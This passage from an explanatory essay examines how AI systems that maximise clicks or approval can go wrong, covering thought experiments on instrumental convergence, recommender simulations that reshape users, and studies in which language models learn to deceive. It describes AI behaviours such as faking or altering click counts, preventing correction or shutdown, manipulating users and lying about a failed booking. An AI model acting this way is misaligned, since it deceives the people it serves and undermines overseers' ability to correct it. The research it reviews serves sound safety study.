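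In Russell's story the cure might be real, so the system isn't cheating. The suffering is a side effect, since the objective counts only the time until a cure. Giving people tumours helps with very few goals, so it isn't a convergent step, but getting control over everyone's body would help with many. Russell takes that control for granted, and also assumes that the system would treat "as quickly as possible" as overriding everything else its users care about.

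Thorstad objects to this last assumption. He accepts that a goal could go badly wrong if people had to program it as a simple instruction, such as maximising the time viewers spend watching videos. But he sees no reason to think a superintelligence would understand instructions so crudely. He asked GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best language model, what it would do as a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours, it answered no, because the aim was to save lives and reduce suffering.

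This is good evidence that a machine can understand what people mean when they ask it to cure cancer, so a story can't simply assume that it would misunderstand the request. It is weaker evidence about what a machine would do, because Thorstad asked about an obviously monstrous plan and the model had no laboratory to run or deadline to meet. A system might also understand what people want and still pursue something else.

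### "But why wouldn't you just ...?"

Kaufman collected these examples because people who doubted the risk kept asking him for one. He wrote in July 2017 that he had never seen an example that made him say "yes, I see how that could happen", and that they all seemed "kind of silly". A critic could easily ask why anyone would do such a thing, or why they wouldn't just do something else. He thought this made critics much less willing to engage. By contrast, he found it very easy to think of examples for other threats to humanity's survival. The last column below lists questions that such a critic might ask.

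| Goal | Main kind of harm | What the story depends on most | Obvious question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove the Riemann hypothesis | Instrumental convergence | A single goal and great power | Why not limit the hardware it can use? |
| Make as many paperclips as possible | Instrumental convergence | A single, unbounded goal and great power | Who wants that many paperclips? |
| Calculate digits of pi | Instrumental convergence | A single, unbounded goal and great power | Why not stop after a trillion digits? |
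| Write as many cards as possible (Turry) | Instrumental convergence | An unbounded goal and great power | Why not ask for 1,000 a day? |
| Make a trading account as large as possible | Any of the three, depending on what the trader can do | An unbounded goal and powers beyond trading | Why not let it only place orders? |
| Reduce the incidence of cancer | Specification gaming | A literal reading and great skill in biology | Why not count deaths from all causes? |
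| Cure cancer as quickly as possible | Side effect | A literal reading and great power | Why not require patients' consent? |

Kaufman asked for better examples, but the only response he reports is in a footnote. He had raised the problem with an acquaintance called Owen, who later said he had spoken to 80,000 Hours and that they might replace their cancer example. This was a concession about one story, and it didn't include a better one. In Russell's version, published two years later, the machine has a more believable reason for its plan, but a critic can still ask why nobody told it to respect consent.

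The complaint applies only partly to one example in Kaufman's list. Jessica Taylor, Yudkowsky and two co-authors imagine researchers who use an advanced system to plan a search for a cure for Parkinson's disease. The researchers might approve a plan to rent computers, but they might reject one that filled the world with robotic laboratories and badly damaged the environment. The goal is realistic, and both plans are recognisable ways to speed up research. But the researchers see the plan before anyone carries it out, so they can turn it down. The example would end in disaster only if they missed the damage or let the system act without approval.

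The unrealistic stories can still show, as Russell's coffee model does, that a machine doesn't need malice to have a reason to harm people, though not that a disaster is likely. If one extra line in the instructions would have prevented the disaster, the story is a warning only to people who would leave that line out. But each obvious fix works for only one story. A daily limit on Turry's cards would do nothing about the poisoned drug, and somebody has to think of the right fix in time.

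A fair example should start with a goal people actually set and give the machine only actions it could plausibly take. It should also explain why the obvious fix would fail.

Clicks easily meet the first condition. Companies want clicks because clicks lead to sales, and they can count them every day. They therefore have an ordinary reason to make the mistake Yudkowsky described and turn their own instrumental goal into the machine's final goal. Clicks meet the second condition well for small harms but poorly for large ones. An agent with a budget and rented servers can do more than a program that ranks advertisements, but how it would go on to gain control over humanity would need a separate explanation.

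The third condition is the hardest. A limit on the number of clicks would be easy to set, but a company that earns money from each click has little reason to want one. With a better proxy, such as sales, the agent would still have a reason to avoid a shutdown. The company could keep the ranking program and never build the agent, but it might build the agent because it expects more clicks. That is a believable reason to give software a budget and a server account, but not anything like Turry's power.

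## How could maximising advertising clicks go wrong?

A company that wants software to "maximise clicks" could build any of four systems. They differ in what they can act on and how far ahead they count the results, so they can cause different kinds of harm.

### Four systems that maximise clicks

The simplest is a *click predictor*. Engineers train it on records of past visits to estimate the chance that a particular visitor will click on a particular advertisement. A separate rule then displays the advertisement with the highest estimate. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes this arrangement as common in the industry. The predictor only outputs a number, and training makes that number more accurate. It can do harm by matching people with things that are bad for them, like the high-interest loans in the earlier example, but it can't rent a server or affect whether it stays on.

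A *bandit* algorithm, named after the slot machine, itself chooses which advertisement to show and learns from each showing. It mostly picks whatever has done best so far, but sometimes tries something else to see if it does better. If one of its options is to place the advertisement where the reader's thumb rests, it will soon learn that this gets clicks. A standard bandit treats each showing as a separate problem, so it ignores how today's advertisement might affect what the reader clicks on next week.

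A *reinforcement learner with a long planning horizon* does count that effect. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes the usual way to set one up as a Markov decision process. The state is a record of how the user responded to recent recommendations, and the reward is a click. The system's only action, like the bandit's, is to choose the next item to show. A *discount factor* between 0 and 1 sets how much a future click counts compared with one now. At 0, only the current click matters, while close to 1 it can be worth losing a click today to gain two next month.

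The fourth system is a *language-model agent* that runs a whole campaign, like the earlier agent with a budget and rented servers. People give it a goal in words, and it can browse the web and run its own code. But it may not be much of a maximiser. If it is just a general-purpose model that somebody has asked for more clicks, it could reasonably stop after a successful week.

A company can also train a language model on clicks without turning it into an agent. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a Meta model that suggests new ad wordings to advertisers. The researchers used past advertisements that differed only in their text to train a scoring model, which predicted which version had the higher *click-through rate*, the share of showings that lead to a click. They then trained AdLlama to write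 text that got high scores, with a penalty for length because it tended to write too much.

In a ten-week experiment with 34,849 American advertisers, AdLlama had a click-through rate of about 3.3 per cent, compared with 3.1 per cent for a model that imitated well-written advertisements. The team used clicks as a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to give a clear signal, and did not measure whether readers were better or worse off. AdLlama has far less freedom than an agent because it learned from a fixed set of old data and an advertiser has to choose each text before readers see it.

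### Five ways to get more clicks

The company hopes for a system that *matches advertisements to readers better*. Any harm this causes is a side effect, as it was with the loans.

A system could also change what users want. A games website might show gambling advertisements to people who rarely click on them, until some take up gambling and click every day. Advertisements can also change what people believe. A false claim about a product can win a click immediately, whereas a new taste may take weeks to develop. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, add that a system can change who its users are. Inflammatory articles may attract people with extreme views and drive moderate readers away. Losing people who rarely click raises the click-through rate but not the total number of clicks, so whether this helps depends on how the company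 measures success.

An agent that can run code could *generate fake clicks* by writing a script that opens the page and clicks the advertisement. This is specification gaming, because the advertiser pays for clicks even though nobody has read the advertisement. The other three systems can't do this, but they might be rewarded for somebody else's fake clicks. If bots keep clicking on one advertisement, for example, a bandit will learn to show it more often.

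*Altering the count* would be quicker still, and the chess robot could do the same with its record of wins. An agent with permission to edit the database wouldn't need any readers, advertisements or bots.

Finally, an agent could *secure resources and continued operation*. This is the convergent step, and how much it helps depends on how the agent gets its clicks. A bigger budget buys more space for honest advertising, and more servers can run more fake visitors. An agent that edits the count needs hardly any resources. But if its goal is for the count to stay high, and it expects somebody to correct the count later, it has a reason to prevent the correction.

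| Way to get more clicks | Knowledge needed | Access needed | Horizon needed | Systems that could do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match advertisements better | Who clicks on what | Influence over which advertisement appears | One showing | All four |
| Change what users want | How today's advertisement affects later clicks, or enough trial and error to find out | Repeated contact with the same people | Many showings | The long-horizon learner and the agent on purpose, the other two by accident |
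| Generate fake clicks | How the site records clicks and detects fraud | Ability to run code or pay people | Minutes | The agent |
| Alter the count | Where the company stores the count | Permission to edit it, or a way to break in | Moments | The agent |
| Secure resources and continued operation | What money and servers can do, and who could stop the agent | Accounts, money and servers | Until the investment pays off, or past the expected shutdown | The agent |

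The two quickest ways to cheat need no long-term plan. Giving the agent a short horizon therefore does little to stop it from cheating if it can edit the database, although it removes most of the agent's reason to escape a shutdown next month.

### How the horizon changes the best plan

Suppose a system can either match a reader's current tastes or try to reshape them. Matching them earns 0.05 clicks a round, or one click for every 20 showings. Trying to reshape them earns only 0.03 clicks a round for the first ten rounds, because the reader doesn't yet like what the system shows, and 0.08 a round after that.

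After *n* rounds, matching has earned 0.05*n* clicks. For any *n* above ten, reshaping has earned 0.3 + 0.08(*n* − 10). The totals are equal when *n* is about 16.7, so reshaping takes the lead in round 17.

| Rounds counted | Clicks from matching | Clicks from reshaping |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 17 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 5.00 | 7.50 |

The reader and the objective are the same in the first and last rows. If an engineer lengthened the horizon from 10 rounds to 100, perhaps to stop the system from annoying people for a quick click, the change would also make reshaping the better plan.

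A discount factor has the same effect. Reshaping loses 0.02 clicks a round for the first 10 rounds and gains 0.03 a round from then on. If the rounds continue forever and the discount factor is *g*, the gain outweighs the loss when *g*¹⁰ is greater than 0.4, so *g* must be above about 0.91.

The example assumes that the reader stays. Suppose some readers get bored and leave after the tenth round, while nobody leaves a system that matches their tastes. Over 100 rounds, matching would then win more clicks if more than about 35 per cent of readers left the other system. Readers may also resist. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who sometimes deliberately ignore recommendations to protect their own tastes, even though this means they consume less. If enough readers did this, the click rate might never reach 0.08.

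The system also has to discover that reshaping works. A bandit would compare 0.03 with 0.05 and soon stop trying it. A long-horizon learner would have to continue through ten bad rounds often enough to learn what happens afterwards.

Companies have good reasons to optimise for longer-term results anyway. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) warns that pursuing immediate engagement alone could reduce long-term value to users. Its method uses earlier signals, including negative reactions, as a proxy for whether people keep coming back. A system rewarded for next month's clicks has more reason to avoid misleading people today, but also more reason to change them. According to *Impatient Bandits*, researchers working on Spotify's recommendations aimed to help listeners form lasting habits because they hypothesised that this would make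 listeners more satisfied. The same method could encourage habits that listeners would rather not have.

### Does a person have to click?

Suppose an agent's final goal is to maximise the number of clicks recorded in the company's log. People are one source of those clicks, but a script could generate them more easily. If the agent could fill the log without readers, it would have no reason to keep them happy, or even alive.

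Suppose the company changes the objective to clicks by human beings, and the agent can't fool the test the company uses to recognise them. The agent now needs people, but their welfare matters only where it affects clicks. Their health matters if illness keeps them away from their screens, and their savings matter if advertisers pull out when nobody can afford to buy anything. A person who stays up all night clicking counts for more than one who goes for a walk, so an agent powerful enough to control how people spend their time would have a reason to keep them in front of a screen.

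The new wording therefore rules out some of the worst outcomes but does not make the objective safe. It also depends on the company being able to tell people from software, and sometimes the intended audience is software. *Exploring LLM biases to manipulate AI search overview* (2026) trained a model to rewrite the short descriptions in search results so that AI-written summaries would cite them. This worked on many of the summarising systems, although some were robust to it. A description can therefore become more likely to be cited without becoming more useful to people.

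### Three simulations of recommenders that change their users

Kasirzadeh and Evans trace the worry about reshaping to Stuart Russell, who argued in 2019 that a reinforcement learner might choose recommendations for their long-term influence on people. In the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he suggested it was probably best not to use reinforcement learning with a fixed objective in systems that deal with people. Over the next three years, three groups tested Russell's argument on simulated users, whose tastes they could observe directly.

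Krueger and colleagues asked whether a system that isn't supposed to plan ahead might still change its users. They began with a game in which a program either cooperates or defects each round. Defecting gains it half a point now but loses it a whole point in the next round. A program that maximises only its current round's score should always defect, so if it cooperates, something in its training has started to favour its future score.

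Ordinary algorithms almost always defected. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs many copies of a program at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often cooperated, because those that had been cooperating tended to have better scores when programs were chosen for copying. No individual program had to plan ahead. Programs trained with Q-learning, another common method, also kept cooperating in three runs out of five, even with a discount factor of 0 and no copying.

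The team then simulated a news site on which a program predicted which article each visitor would click. Showing an article made that type of visitor more interested in its topic, and visitors returned more often if they liked the top article. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but also changed the visitors' interests and the mix of visitors faster. At the same level of accuracy, programs trained this way caused larger shifts than those trained without it only when accuracy was above 60 per cent, which suggests that weaker programs could not exploit the effect.

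Krueger and colleagues also tried moving each program to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that it would not benefit from its own changes. This worked well in the game but not on the news site. Visitors' interests shifted even without population-based training, because the researchers had built that effect into the simulation. Their result is therefore that the training method can make a supposedly short-sighted click predictor act as though it had a longer horizon.

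Kasirzadeh and Evans studied a system that was meant to look ahead. It recommended 30 articles to each user, choosing each time from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing news source. A "strong left" user began with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance for each of the other kinds. Each time the system showed such users a right-wing article, their chance of clicking on left-wing articles rose, to a maximum of 75 per cent. The same rule applied in reverse to right-wing users. The researchers based this rule on evidence that seeing opposing views on social media can make people more polarised, but they stressed that their version was greatly simplified.

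They trained the system with Q-learning and a discount factor of 0.999. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what they liked. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked, before switching to left-wing ones for the second half. It did the opposite with right-wing users. Centrists mostly got centrist articles, since nothing the system showed them changed their tastes. Its method also worked on four kinds of user that were not included in training. As in the horizon example, it gave up clicks at first to get more later.

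A much cruder system earned a similar number of clicks. It chose sources at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever had done best, so it polarised users only by chance. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training repeatedly produced the manipulative method although a safer one was nearly as good. But in this simulation at least, a company could also give up the manipulation without losing many clicks.

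They also explain why changing users is harder to prevent than altering the count. Some proposed remedies for altering the count assume that the right way to score the system stays the same whatever it does. But users' tastes change, and a recommender needs to respond to them. A company could reward the system for the clicks it would expect from a fixed model of the user's earlier tastes, but then someone who became interested in politics for their own reasons would keep getting recommendations that left it out.

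Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to reduce this problem by scoring recommendations in three ways. They scored how much users enjoyed the recommendations at the time, how well the recommendations suited users' initial tastes, and how well they suited the tastes users would have developed under random recommendations. They used random recommendations as a rough stand-in for having no recommender. In the penalised versions below, training gave equal weight to all three scores.

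| System | Engagement at the time | Judged by initial tastes | Judged by tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short horizon, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-horizon system got the most engagement but gave people things that their earlier selves would not have valued. The short-horizon system shifted their tastes in the same direction, but less. The penalty largely fixed the problem for the long-horizon system but reduced its engagement by about 30 per cent. The paper describes this loss as slight, though a business that earns money from engagement might not consider it so.

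Carroll and colleagues chose a simulation in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate, and they say that not all real settings would be like this. The simulated users gradually adopted whatever tastes were easiest to satisfy, and some tastes made their choices more predictable and so more profitable. Together, the three studies are good evidence that ordinary training can produce systems that change people when doing so is possible and highly rewarded. They can't show how often real advertisements meet those conditions, or how large the effect would be.

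### From choosing items to writing them

More recent work studies language models instead of recommenders, because language models can write whatever gets the best response. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on approval from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. A company that checked a random sample of conversations might easily miss the manipulation.

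El and Zou (2025) tested something closer to advertising in *Moloch's Bargain*. They had two small language models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for real products. Another model played 20 different customers and chose between pairs of pitches, and the researchers trained Qwen and Llama on the winning pitches. They ran similar experiments with election messages and social media posts. Harmful content usually increased after training, even though the researchers had instructed the models to be truthful.

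The increases were often large in relative terms but small in absolute ones. Training raised the share of Llama's pitches that misrepresented the product from 2.28 per cent to at most 2.60 per cent. In social media posts, Qwen's rate of disinformation nearly tripled, from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent, but Llama's fell from 7.78 to 5.53 per cent. The paper's summary pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two training methods. The method that increased sales by 6.3 per cent raised deceptive marketing by only 5.7 per cent.

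The improvement in persuasion carried over to people, who preferred the trained Llama's product description to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons. These models didn't need to plan far ahead, because each pitch was judged separately. Competition for attention can therefore make advertisements somewhat less honest even when the model has no plan to change what people want.

*Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes something closer to altering the click count. Developers often train a language model by showing raters two of its answers and asking which is better. Suppose the model's best answers also tend to mention a particular brand. Raters choose them for their quality, but the data doesn't record the reason, so training may also reward mentioning the brand. The model can influence its own training this way without access to any database. Unlike an agent that edits the click count,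 it leaves the record accurate, because the raters did prefer those answers.

Language models could also reshape tastes over many conversations. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a model that knows a person's values and emotional weaknesses might gradually shift their preferences in commercially valuable directions. The paper does not measure this effect, which would be hard to test outside a simulation.

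*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) helps to explain why click records alone can't show whether a system has matched people's tastes or changed them. Suppose a platform promotes cookery videos for a month, and people keep watching more of them afterwards. The promotion may have given them a new interest. Or it may have given the system evidence of an interest they already had, so that the feed has changed to include what it should have recommended all along, while their tastes have stayed the same. Both explanations predict more clicks on cookery videos.

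## What have systems that optimise clicks and engagement done in practice?

In the 2019 *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Russell gave social media systems that maximise click-throughs as an example of machines with the wrong objective. LeCun, who worked on AI at Facebook, replied that the company had stopped maximising click-throughs several years before the debate and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years before it. He said Facebook had also limited the spread of clickbait and favoured posts shared by friends over posts from publishers. Russell answered that this "makes my point for me", because Facebook had given the wrong objective to a platform that was not very clever but reached billions of people for hours every day.

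LeCun cited no company documents for this history. He described the changes as an ordinary correction of bad side effects, but clickbait was the only side effect he named, and he did not say whether users or the business had suffered. If his account is accurate, it supports both men. As Russell said, capable people gave a powerful system an objective that they later had to replace. But they were able to replace it, and the system did nothing to stop them because it could only rank posts. Russell added that the new objective was presumably just as fixed as the old one, and that nobody could switch the platform off because it belonged to a company that maximises profit. In that case, the people who earn money from the system would be the ones preventing a shutdown.

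How strongly such cases support the argument about instrumental convergence depends on how the harm arose. The system may have *planned* a way to get more clicks that included the harmful step. The harm may have been a *by-product of selection*, because training or ranking kept whatever got clicks. Or people may have known about the harm and made a *business decision* to accept it. Only the first resembles the reasoning of Omohundro's chess robot. At Facebook, clickbait looks like a by-product of selection, and changing the objective was a business decision.

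### What engagement ranking shows people

Other companies went on ranking posts by engagement. In April 2023 Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would reply to a tweet, repost it or linger on it for two minutes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested the effects of this ranking on 806 American users in February 2023. For each user they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's system had chosen and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. This comparison helps separate the effect of the ranking from the user's choice of whom to follow. The users then answered questions about all the tweets, in random order.

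The table shows how the tweets chosen by the ranking system differed from the newest ones. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the answers varied among the newest tweets.

| What users reported | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Wanting to see more tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

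The political tweets the system chose were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, each by 0.24 standard deviations, and they left readers feeling worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations. Readers felt more anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness, the four emotions in the survey. The researchers had expected them to feel happier and less angry, because platforms test their rankings to see which ones keep people coming back.

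The last row is the most direct evidence that engagement is a poor proxy for what people want. Twitter's own tests had shown that the ranking made people spend more time on the platform, but users said they wanted less of the political material it chose. The ranking probably favoured that material as a by-product of selecting for engagement. A system that scores tweets by predicted engagement will favour angry ones if they get more replies, without any plan to make people angry.

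Milli and colleagues also tried ranking the same tweets by what users said they wanted. Readers saw less anger and hostility, but mainly because they saw fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility towards their opponents stayed about the same. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, so a platform with millions might do better. But the result suggests that people's stated wishes, like clicks, are an imperfect proxy.

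### Do these systems change their users?

Russell went further in the debate, warning that a reinforcement learner "will learn how to manipulate the human to maximize its objective". The Twitter study shows that ranking can change what people see and how they feel just after reading it, but it looked at each user's feed at a single moment, so it does not show that people stay changed.

Evidence of lasting change is weaker. According to Milli and colleagues, Guess and colleagues (2023) found that Facebook's and Instagram's ranking had no significant effect on users' hostility towards the other political side between two weeks and three months after the experiment began. Studies of YouTube found that viewers often reached extreme channels through their own subscriptions or through links on other websites, which suggests that many of them were looking for such material. Before these studies,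 many people had suspected that YouTube's recommendations led viewers to such channels step by step.

People's choices therefore explain a good deal, but they are hard to separate completely from the ranking. Users tend to follow accounts that the system has shown them, so over the years it also influences whom they follow. Writers may learn to post whatever the system rewards, which would change the newest tweets as well as those the system selects. An experiment that changes some users' feeds for three months would miss this effect, because everyone would still be reading tweets by the same writers.

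We can also learn little from the audits about the kind of system Russell had in mind. Twitter's ranking predicted how a user would respond to a particular tweet, whereas the clearest manipulation in the simulations described earlier came from learners with a long planning horizon. The small effects in the Facebook and Instagram experiment are good evidence that the ranking on those platforms did not quickly polarise people, but weak evidence about what a long-horizon learner would do.

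### Scam advertisements at Meta

Advertising for scams is a clearer case of harm, because the victims lose money. In November 2025 the Reuters journalist Jeff Horwitz reported on internal documents from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram (his article is on the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*). According to the documents, Meta estimated that it showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, and projected that about 10 per cent of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertising for scams and banned goods. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the documents gave a selective view and that the 10 per cent estimate was rough and included many legitimate advertisements, but he did not give a corrected figure.

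Part of this harm came from how the system chose advertisements. Meta personalises them according to users' interests, so somebody who clicked on a scam was likely to see more scams. This is similar to the earlier example of the loan advertisements. The system needs only a record that a person clicks on offers of this kind, and doesn't have to identify them as scams. As a by-product, this selection concentrates the harm on the people most likely to fall for scams.

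But Meta did know which advertisers were suspicious. Its automated systems estimated the chance that each one was committing fraud, and the company banned those at 95 per cent or above. It charged likely scammers below that threshold more for advertising space. These "penalty bids" were meant to discourage them, and Stone said that tests had shown fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue. Meta was therefore using the kind of safeguard LeCun had recommended, an extra term in the objective that counts against harm. Whether such a term works depends on its size, and people at Meta chose both the penalty and the threshold for a ban.

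According to the documents, in the first half of 2025 Meta did not allow the team that vetted suspicious advertisers to take actions that would cost the company more than 0.15 per cent of its revenue, about $135 million. Stone said that this figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Another document compared possible fines of up to $1 billion with the $3.5 billion that Meta earned every six months from the scam advertisements with the highest legal risk.

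Meta's experience with Chinese advertisers suggests how much these decisions mattered. In a second article, in December 2025, Reuters reported that a team at Meta had cut the share of Chinese advertising revenue that came from scams and other banned content from 19 to 9 per cent in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on new Chinese advertising agencies. By the middle of 2025 the share had risen to about 16 per cent. Stone said that the team had always been temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had not ordered its closure.

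So the problem was this large mainly because of a business decision. The company could measure the harm and had ways to reduce it, but weighed these against the revenue it would lose. A cleverer advertising system would not necessarily have helped, because the existing one already gave people the information they needed to block far more scams.

### Language models trained to win customers

Language models can write misleading advertisements, not just choose them. The table shows El and Zou's results for models trained on winning messages and on predicting what the simulated audience thought. The gains that the paper calls "sales", "vote share" and "engagement" come from direct comparisons with the untrained model, where 50 per cent would be a tie.

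| Task and model | Comparisons won | Harm measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
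| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Some of the false statements were minor inventions. In one sales pitch, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, a detail that was not in the product description. In a post about a bombing in Pakistan, it raised the death toll from the "at least 78" in the news report to 80.

The results do not show that the lies won people over. Qwen misrepresented products more often after training but hardly sold any better, while Llama became more popular on social media as its disinformation fell. El and Zou report a strong positive correlation between success and harm in eight of ten cases, but each case compares only the original model and two trained versions. The increases in harm look like a by-product of training on winning messages, because the models learned from everything in those messages, including claims that had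 nothing to do with why they won.

A year later, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger effect in a related experiment, though not an exact replication. The experiment used records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A small language model played the prosecutor and tried over three turns to persuade a second model, playing a juror, that the defendant was guilty. Its reward was the rise in the juror's estimated probability of guilt, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could check whether the prosecutor invented facts.

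When the juror began with only a 10 per cent belief in guilt, the prosecutor invented about one fact per trial before training and more than six afterwards. It also invented more facts after training in two tasks it had not trained on, selling a house and giving nutrition advice. Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with greater persuasion, but the reward did not distinguish them from dishonest ones.

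The team then asked the models whether their own invented claims were true, to test whether the inventions were lies or mistakes. Trained models judged more of these claims true than untrained ones did, especially when still playing the prosecutor. So some inventions were probably mistakes that training had made more common. Others are harder to explain as mistakes, because some models listed the forbidden tactics in their written reasoning and then used them.

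Teaching the models to spot invented facts made them almost perfectly accurate at that task but barely reduced their use of dishonest or coercive tactics. Penalising each such tactic cut their use by more than half, but also made the models less persuasive than those trained without the penalty. As with Meta's penalty bids, including the harm in the objective helped, but made the system less effective at its original objective.

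Other recent experiments have had mixed results. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), language models negotiating a deal tended to be more deceptive the harder they pursued their own gain. After training, their language remained bland, but they made offers that the other side should have refused. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports that 50 steps of reinforcement learning towards a business goal changed the rate of deception by only two percentage points, which could easily be chance. Longer training might have had more effect, but the result shows that rewarding a commercial outcome does not immediately make a model more deceptive.

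### Models trained on users' approval

Williams and Carroll's experiments with simulated users come closest to showing a planned route to a goal, although the model they started with already had safety training. In one task, the model had to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to say the booking had succeeded.

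The researchers then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The trained model stopped lying about the booking but started to talk users out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This was harder to detect and also avoided the bad rating. Mixing in ordinary safety training data did not help much either, even when it made up three-quarters of the total. The trained models often did no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

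The switch from lying to discouraging travel looks like planning, but training could have produced it without any. The model gave slightly different replies, and training strengthened those that got good ratings and passed the filter. Williams and Carroll also looked at the reasoning a model wrote before advising users about problems such as drug use. This reasoning usually justified harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often it openly accepted deceiving people for their supposed benefit. That is some evidence of strategy, but the researchers warn that a model's written reasoning may not show what led to its answer.

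The model also did not need a long planning horizon to behave harmfully, as the conversations lasted only one or two turns. Harmful behaviour did not clearly increase when the team tried horizons of up to ten steps, but they attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective.

A milder version of this happened outside the laboratory. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with users. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites OpenAI's post-mortem. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) quotes OpenAI's explanation that a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had kept the problem in check.

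*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains mathematically how this can happen. Training on people's preferences makes a model more sycophantic if sycophantic answers are over-represented among the high-scoring ones. Suppose 20 per cent of a model's answers flatter the user, and users give a thumbs-up to 40 per cent of the flattering answers but only 30 per cent of the others. Out of 100 answers, users will like 8 flattering ones and 24 others, so a quarter of the liked answers are flattering. If the developer trains each new version to imitate the liked answers, about 82 per cent of the model's answers will be flattering after ten rounds with the same users. Real training is more complicated, but the example shows how a small preference can grow into a strong tendency without the model planning anything.

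### Has a click optimiser tried to protect itself?

None of these studies and documents describes a system that tried to preserve itself or gain resources, for example by resisting being switched off, copying itself, or gathering money or computing power to win more clicks. LeCun says Facebook changed its system's objective without resistance from the system. OpenAI also withdrew its sycophantic update.

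This is only weak evidence that such systems never would. The ranking systems could only order posts and advertisements, and the language models in these experiments mostly wrote text. They had no way to protect themselves from a shutdown, and the researchers were not testing for that. The evidence therefore supports the worry about badly chosen proxies much better than it supports instrumental convergence. To look for convergent behaviour, researchers need agents that can run commands and find out that somebody plans to stop them.

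A click optimiser can gain resources and stay in use without seeking either, because people find it profitable. When Jiang and colleagues tested AdLlama, the Meta model that suggests wordings for advertisements, advertisers who had it chose to use more of what it wrote, creating 18.5 per cent more versions of their advertisements than those with the older model. Meta's reported limit on lost revenue likewise protected its advertising business, which Zuckerberg told investors would pay for the company's spending on AI. The part of Russell's argument that the evidence supports best is that a system that earns a great deal of money can be hard to switch off even if it does nothing to protect itself.

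## Why would success at a narrow goal damage what the goal leaves out?

*Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014), a comment on Edge.org, gives a general reason to expect harm from a system that succeeds at a narrow goal. Russell wrote that when a system controls many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may find the result very bad. He compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

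This happens because the variables usually compete for the same resources. On a news page, every advertisement takes up space that could have gone to the article. A program that lays out the page solely to maximize clicks on advertisements will keep cutting the article until further cuts would drive away so many readers that clicks fall. In the online entry *Edge instantiation*, a machine tries to make as many smiling faces as possible. Its objective doesn't mention size, but its best plan is to make each face tiny because that leaves material for more faces.

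Giving the omitted variable some weight may not help. If a unit of page space earns 1 point when it holds an advertisement and 0.9 points when it holds part of the article, the highest-scoring page is still all advertisements. *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, connects Russell's point to linear programming, the mathematics of problems like this one, where each unit always adds the same amount. If such a problem has a best solution, at least one best solution is at a corner of the range of possibilities.

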